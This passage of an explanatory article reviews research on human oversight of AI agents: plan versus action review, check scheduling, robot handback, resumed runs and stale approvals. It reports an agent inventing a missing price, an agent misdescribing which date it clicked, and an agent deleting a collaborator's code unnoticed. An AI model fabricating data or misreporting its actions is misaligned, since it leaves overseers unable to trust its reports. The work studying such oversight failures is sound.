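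Across all six tasks, correct outcomes averaged 54% without review, 47% with plan review, 53% with action review and 56% with both. He and colleagues found that neither form of review consistently helped, though they judged that checking actions helped more reliably than editing plans. Taking part in both planning and execution increased people's mental workload. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

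He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because a clear, logical structure made them look convincing. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary how convincing the plans looked, so the experiment doesn't establish it.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and a current model would make fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are a poor guide to how agents perform in 2026. The finding about trust may hold for longer, because it concerns how people read plans, and a model that writes better could make a flawed plan even more convincing. But the participants were crowdworkers handling simulated money, who earned £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, so they had less at stake than a developer reading a plan for their own code.

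### How often to check along the way

People can also check the work partway through, when there is something concrete to look at but not yet much to redo. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when those checks should happen. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, participants typically went back to the start, searched for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

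Each check takes time, but a late check means a longer search and more work to repeat. Suppose a user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time to complete the task correctly is

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + f + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j. The user spends time c on the check. With probability P everything since the last check is correct, and V(j) is the shortest expected time for what remains after step j. F(m) is the probability that the first mistake was at step m. In that case the user spends D(m) finding it and f explaining the correction, the agent spends R(m, j) redoing steps m to j, and the process continues from the last correct step. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time on any schedule. A program works backwards from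 the final step to find the best place for each check.

In one of their tasks, a cooking game with 16 steps, each step takes the agent 10 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150 seconds. If the user checks after step 4 instead, it has to redo only three steps, which takes 30 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and the cooking game. The researchers assumed success rates of 87.5–93% per step, so only about a third of runs would finish without a mistake. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end, and the agent made its mistake at the same point both times.

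The scheduled checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Nearly all the benefit came from early mistakes, where the saving was about 29%, compared with about 2% for mistakes in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had only the latest steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

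The comparison favours checking because every run contained a mistake. With a more reliable agent, many checks would find nothing, although the formula would schedule fewer of them. It also assumes that people notice a mistake when they look. In the earlier observations, people missed a mistake in 5 of 40 runs, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself.

The experiment also doesn't compare plans with actions. The alternative was a single check at the end, and people always looked after the agent had acted, which is too late if it has already sent a message. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest compulsory stops before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. They think early mistakes often come from a misunderstood goal, so their result about those mistakes supports reviewing the plan, but only if people can spot the misunderstanding when they read it.

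### Reviewing the plan in place of the work

Developers already put much of their effort into plans. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. These users drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they meant, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. *Hedwig* (2026) suggests a similar preference for occasional involvement. Of the 21 experienced users it surveyed, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

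Such preferences don't show that people catch more mistakes this way. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and reviewed finished work by reading the plan instead of following each action. Agents often depart from their plans, so even a developer who judged the plan perfectly could approve work that didn't match it.

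The sample was only 17 developers, 12 of them from the same company. They also tended to give agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip monitoring. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes other developers who concentrated on planning so that they would have less to supervise later, but who also kept the plan visible to the agent throughout the work instead of relying on it to remember. Some had several agents draft a plan and looked for disagreements between them, which can expose a weak assumption that is easy to miss in a single well-written plan.

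An overview can mislead people even after the work is finished. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to decide whether Magentic-UI had answered questions correctly. The researchers compared three kinds of summary, all prepared by hand from runs that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
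| A written explanation linked to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| A checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People using the flowchart, which most closely resembles a plan, missed the most wrong answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The sensible steps made them confident in the answer, even though it depended on how the agent had carried out each step.

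The difference between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23, and each summary came with different questions, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. People also spent longest on the wrong answers when they used the checklist, about nine minutes compared with seven for the flowchart. A third study used runs of the newer GPT-5 and tested a checklist linked to the agent's full record. Its twelve participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

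### What a plan or a call can reveal

Some of these failures had little to do with how carefully people read the plan, because the fault wasn't visible in it. In the study by He and colleagues, 235 of the 717 runs with a perfect plan still ended with a wrong result. In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right action but gave it a wrong argument, such as an incorrect value. Nearly all the rest involved an action that the software couldn't carry out.

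The reverse is also true. When an agent chooses old branches by the wrong rule, each deletion command may still look correct.

| Fault | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses branches by the wrong rule | The plan, if it states the rule |
| The agent omits a backup | The plan, before any work begins |
| The agent enters the wrong date | The call, or the page afterwards |
| The agent replaces a missing price with an estimate | The calculation or the final answer, if the agent discloses it |

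The last two happened in the user studies. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent reported that it had clicked on 4 July when the screen showed 9 July. A reviewer who read only the agent's description would have approved it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked Magentic-UI how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and made one up. Only three of the six people noticed. They could hardly have foreseen this from the plan, because the agent wrote it before failing to find the price, and visiting the aquarium's website was a good action.

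To compare how well people judge plans and actions, researchers would need to plant the same fault at both levels. The study by He and colleagues didn't do this, and its closest comparison is between two different tasks. In the currency trades, the fault was in the plan. In the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correct outcomes rose from none to 10–13% when people could edit the currency plan, and from 3–6% to 22–23% when they could check the actions for the trip. The larger gain for the trip doesn't show that people judge actions better, because the faults were too different to compare. The currency fault required people to remember a formatting rule, while the trip fault required them to compare an itinerary with the request.

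Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues answer this question, since their participants reviewed work that the agent had already done. A fair test would use a fault that can appear in either a plan or a single action, such as deleting branches from the shared server when the user meant local ones. Researchers could give all reviewers the same user request, randomly show each one either a plan that names the server or the exact deletion command, and count both the faults they catch and the harmless proposals they reject. They would also need to record total review time, because one plan may replace dozens of approval prompts.

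## Handing control back without a fixed sequencer

A reviewer who catches a fault sometimes corrects it by hand instead of explaining it to the agent, which then has to continue from work it didn't do. Kortenkamp and colleagues studied this problem in robots. When a person acted in the robot's place and then returned control to it, a step called handback, the robot didn't know what had changed around it or how much of the task was complete. In their extreme example, a person forgets to secure a fastener that the robot expects to be secure. They thought small side effects would be more common, such as a tool left at a slightly different angle. They used the term context registration for keeping the robot's picture of the world and the task consistent with what people have done.

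### How 3T followed a person's work

3T's sequencer already stored the pending step and the condition that would show it had succeeded. The monitors were separate from the skills that acted, so the software could leave them on while a person did the step. Kortenkamp and colleagues described the robot as "watching and thinking, but not doing". Sometimes the person's method called for a different sensor. For example, if the electronic control was not working and someone had to throw a switch by hand, the robot could watch with a camera instead of reading the device's signal.

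The robot also had to check for unexpected results. In the simulated job with the light, the user closed the right arm on a fire extinguisher by mistake, and the sequencer waited until the left arm had grasped the light. A robot that checked only for the left arm's grasp would have carried on with no record of what was in its right hand. The programmers had anticipated such mistakes, so their procedure for a grasp by a human included a visual scan of every other arm the user could have commanded. The scan recorded where the extinguisher was. When the user later told the robot to empty its right arm, it put the extinguisher in the storage pouch.

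When the robot resumed autonomous work, it checked only the states that the person's actions were likely to have affected. After a grasp, it checked all its manipulators but not the rest of the station. This kept the check short, but programmers had to work out in advance which steps might leave the robot's memory wrong. Kortenkamp and colleagues found this a burden and hoped that a planner could eventually produce recovery plans as needed.

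In the 1999 TaskBoard project, Kortenkamp and colleagues changed when the robot looked for objects. An earlier phase had relied on periodic camera scans of the whole work area, which were slow and resource-intensive. The new software located an object when the robot was about to use it, if the stored location was old or an operation had just failed. A person could therefore move the battery without telling the robot, which would look for it again before relying on an old position.

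These methods could miss a change a person made if no programmer had connected it with the step, so the 1997 requirements also included periodic monitors for unexpected changes and a way for people to report changes the robot couldn't sense. Neither paper measures how often the robot resumed with incorrect information about the world.

### What a language-model agent lacks

In the basic agent loop, no separate program records which step is pending. The model has to infer it from the context, and the harness may have replaced part of the context with a summary. If someone changes a file after the model has read it, the old text also stays in the context, with nothing to show that it is out of date.

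The harness usually has no list of what each step can change, either. A developer could write one for a narrow tool. Archiving an email, for example, affects that email and two folders. But nobody could write a useful list for a shell, because it can start almost any program. The person who takes over may also use software that the agent can't reach.

Agents have an advantage over the robots, because reading a file or querying a database takes far less effort than scanning a workbench with a camera. A language model can also interpret a change that nobody anticipated, such as a comment explaining why the user rewrote a function. But these abilities only help if the agent checks for changes, and the basic loop doesn't require it to.

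### Four forms of handback

The simplest case is a user editing a file during a run. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59% of the real coding sessions it analysed. The user can save the file while the agent is still working, so there may be no formal handback. If the agent then relies on the earlier version in its context, it may overwrite the user's change or write code that depends on a function the user has removed.

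A user may also take over an agent's browser, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes for a product that OpenAI has since withdrawn. When a task required a login, the agent paused and asked the user to take control of its virtual browser. The harness took no screenshots while the user was in control, which protected passwords. Afterwards the agent tried to continue from where it had left off, but OpenAI warned that the agent might have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again.

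This was the reverse of 3T, where monitoring continued while the person worked. The agent could see the page on which the user had finished, but not what the user had done to get there. If the user had logged in and then changed the delivery address, that page might not show the change. Privacy is a good reason not to watch, but not watching makes it more important to check afterwards. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that an interrupted agent would pick up where it left off "without losing previous progress", but that doesn't cover changes the user has made in the meantime.

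In the third form, a saved run resumes after a pause, and the software may be wrong about the task even if the person only answered a question. LangChain warns that a resumed run restarts the node, the block of the program that contains the pause, instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. Any code in the node before the pause therefore runs again. If that code created a customer record, it may create a duplicate. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause, move them to a separate node or make them safe to repeat.

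In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer described nodes whose work was supposed to run exactly once so that a person could verify it. Splitting each node in two would keep the work from re-running, but to the developer this felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer asked whether there was a supported way for a node to detect that it was resuming.

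Cloudflare's harness avoids the repetition by taking the results of completed calls from a log. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that the program then gets the same values as the first time. But if it read a price on Monday and the approval arrives on Friday, it continues with Monday's price. Developers can have the harness repeat a read instead, provided the program can handle a different result. For each call, they have to choose between the risk of repeating an action and the risk of acting on old information.

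A refused or edited tool call is the easiest handback to follow, because the person's decision goes through the harness, which can pass it on to the model. In Letta, for example, the model receives the reviewer's reason for a refusal. But the model's context contains no record of what the person does elsewhere. If a user refuses a deletion and then deletes the right records in another window, only the refusal appears in the context.

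### A database change made by hand

Suppose an agent is upgrading an online shop to a version that stores prices in pence instead of pounds. It plans to back up the database, take the shop offline, multiply every price by 100, start the new version and reopen the shop. It completes the first two steps and asks for approval to convert the prices. The user thinks the command is clumsy, refuses it, converts the prices by hand and writes, "Done, carry on."

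That message seems to settle the matter, but the agent has several things to find out before it starts the new version.

| Question | How the agent could answer it | Possible result of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user convert the live database or a test copy? | Compare some live prices with the backup | The shop sells a £20 item for 20 pence |
| Did the user convert every price? | Compare all of them, including sale prices in other tables | Some items sell at a hundredth of their price |
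| Will the deployment tool convert them again? | Read the tool's list of completed changes | A £20 item costs £2,000 |
| Did the user change or pause anything else? | Look for unexpected differences, then ask | Stock updates remain switched off |

Working on the test copy is like grasping with the wrong arm. The user has performed the right action on the wrong object, and checking for the intended result would reveal the mistake. The deployment tool can cause a less obvious problem. Many such tools keep a list of the database changes they have applied and run any that are missing from it, so they may try to repeat a change the user has already made by hand.

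A sequencer like 3T's would have stored the condition that every live price must be 100 times its value in the backup. It could have monitored that condition while the user worked, and waited if it didn't hold. It would have accounted for the stock updates only if a programmer had thought to include them. The agent depends on the user to mention changes like that, and the user may have forgotten them by the time the conversion is finished.

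All the agent's checks in this case only read data, so it can finish them without changing anything. The exact comparison could produce a false alarm. If the user corrected a wrong price during the conversion, that price won't match the backup, and the agent should ask before changing it.

### Substitutes for the sequencer

Developers can keep a task list outside the model so that it isn't lost when the context is summarised. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested six models that took over unfinished work from another model. A structured record of the task's state helped all six recover relevant evidence from a code repository, and it helped most of them continue the work. The continuation tests used 739 synthetic tasks and only handoffs between models, so they don't show whether such a record stays accurate when a person does one of the steps.

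A list is only as reliable as the method for marking its steps complete. If the model marks them, the agent in the shop may mark the conversion complete because the user wrote "Done". *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures*, by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, describes a stronger version for space station procedures. Each step could include conditions that had to hold before it started, while it ran and after it finished. Software could compare station readings with the required values, while a tracker showed the crew which steps were complete.

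A harness could do the same if each step of an agent's plan came with a test, such as a query that compares the prices with the backup. The harness would run the test at handback, whoever had done the step. Someone would have to write the tests, though, and a model that got the plan wrong could put the same mistake into them. This approach would work better for deployments, where people know the steps beforehand, than for debugging, where the next step depends on what the agent finds.

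People can also report what they have changed. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted the interface to show the robot's current model of the situation, because a person may not know what information the robot needs. They suggested using the success conditions of the manual steps to decide which questions to ask. In the shop, the harness could respond to "Done, carry on" by asking whether every live price is now in pence and whether anything is still switched off. It could also list the files changed since the pause, so the user wouldn't have to remember them.

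A written report can stop constraining an agent even when the information in it survives. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a document needs a security review before it can be shared outside the company, and nobody has approved it yet. By the time the task reaches the next agent, the record describes the approval as a formality to complete later, so it no longer stops the agent from sending the document. If a person reports that a step must wait, the harness should therefore enforce the wait.

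Another substitute for a fixed sequencer is to make the agent check the current state of its environment after a person changes something manually. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) distinguishes this refresh from replanning, in which the model reconsiders using information already in its context. Replanning alone isn't enough, because an agent working from old prices can produce a plan that makes sense for those prices but not for the current database.

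A harness can often detect when a refresh is due. *Trellis* (2026), a tool that uses a compiler to check an agent's code, stores a hash of each relevant file. If a hash changes, the tool marks earlier results as stale, including those for files that depend on the changed one. It updates some of these results only when the agent next edits the file they apply to, much as the TaskBoard robot located an object only when it was about to use it. Hashes work well for files, but they wouldn't show that someone had already sent an email or paused a job on another server.

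Checkpoints are a weaker substitute than they seem. Loading one restores the agent's record of the run at the pause, but the world may have changed since then, so every resumption raises the problem of context registration again. Undoing the agent's actions is difficult too. Cloudflare lets developers define how to reverse each call, and the harness reverses completed calls, starting with the latest. Calls without a defined reversal stay in effect, and an outside system may have changed since the original call. In the shop, restoring the backup would undo the conversion but also erase any price corrections the user had made.

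### Does an earlier approval still hold?

A person who approves an action judges it by the facts available at the time. *Approved Too Late* (2026), which studies approvals given by a model instead of a person, treats whether an action is acceptable when checked and whether the approval is still valid when the software carries out the action as separate questions. Human review can leave a long gap between the check and the action. Cloudflare's software, for example, can hold a request for months or years.

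*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem with a team that has spent nine of its 10 credits. Two agents each want to spend one more. Either purchase alone would be acceptable, but if the software checks both before either goes through, spending reaches 11. If a person takes an hour to approve one purchase, the other agent has more time to spend the last credit. The harness can prevent overspending by reserving the credit during the review or checking the budget again when the answer arrives.

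*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes tying an approval to one state of the task and one use. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer authorises the payment. Limiting the approval to one use also stops a resumed run from paying twice. In *Faramesh* (2026), the harness records a person's approval as part of the current state and evaluates the action again before running it, so a new restriction can still stop it.

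Existing software doesn't always do this. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that two of the agent frameworks it examined don't reread outside state when an approved tool runs. It also analysed 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in which software went beyond what someone had approved. In five of them, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. LangChain tells developers to reread prices, stock or policies themselves after a long pause and before making a change.

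Cancelling every approval after any change would be impractical, because something is always changing on a busy system. Schreckenghost and colleagues proposed checking whether the goals and constraints behind a plan still hold, and the same test works for approvals. To apply it, the harness needs a record of which facts the approval depended on. If the shop's owner approved starting the new version, that approval depended on all the prices being in pence, but probably not on how many items were in stock.

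Handing control back can also make it unclear what the person has approved. Suppose the user refused the agent's conversion command, did the conversion themselves and said "Done, carry on", but the agent finds that they forgot the sale prices. Because the user refused the earlier command and gave permission to continue after a complete conversion, the agent should report the unconverted prices and ask before converting them, even though the original plan included that work.

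### How well agents handle changes

The closest tests change the code or the conditions of a task while an agent is working, but don't have a person complete a pending step and hand control back. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 coding agents to a chosen point, saved the state and continued from it twice, once without interference and once after a change that mattered to the task. It used 120 scenarios and introduced each change at nine different points. To succeed after the change, an agent had to meet the new requirements without losing work that was still valid.

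| Agent's model | Success without a change | Success after a change | Share of undisturbed successes repeated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 25.1% |

All 17 agents did worse after a change, but results varied widely with the kind of change. For each kind, Huang and colleagues mainly measured how often an agent succeeded both with and without the change. When a user had edited the implementation, Kimi-K3 did so 63.5% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 60.8%. Every agent scored zero when it had to replace out-of-date evidence or when a tool or session changed during the run.

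The result on old evidence is most relevant to handback, because the agent may still have test results from before the person's change. But such different agents each scored zero, with 90 scheduled attempts apiece, which suggests that the checks may have been very strict. An agent failed if it missed a single requirement, and it could also score zero by failing the undisturbed version.

Later changes caused more trouble for the strongest agents, although a few weaker agents did slightly better with later changes than with earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra's combined score was 20 points lower for changes made at the last three points than for changes made at the first three. One possible reason is that by then an agent has done more work based on its earlier understanding of the code.

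One of their cases shows how an agent can damage a person's work without anyone noticing. A collaborator added a programming interface to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent used it at first, then removed it while fixing the original bug. All 39 of the original tests passed because none of them covered the collaborator's addition, so a user who relied on those tests would have approved the result.

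Tan and colleagues found a smaller effect when agents were told about the change. They tested nine models on 200 software problems, inserting an edit near the code the agent was working on and telling the agent that the user had made it. The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Announcing a change may help agents deal with it, but the two benchmarks are too different to show this.

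The edits in this test were also deliberately wrong. They averaged seven lines, and the agent had to revise them to solve the problem. In 63.3% of the failed runs, it kept the conflicting code. People usually take over because they know something the agent doesn't, so keeping a real user's edit would often be right. The test therefore measures whether agents can recover from a user's mistake and doesn't measure whether they preserve good work. When an edit conflicts with the goal, the agent could ask the user, if one is available, which should change.

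Other failed agents replaced the user's code but didn't inspect the repository again or test the affected part. The amount of extra work was a poor sign of whether an agent had recovered. When the user intervened, Claude Opus 4.8 made about six more model calls per task, while GPT 5.5 made about two fewer and its performance fell slightly less. A user who has just handed back control therefore can't tell from extra model calls whether the agent has checked their changes.
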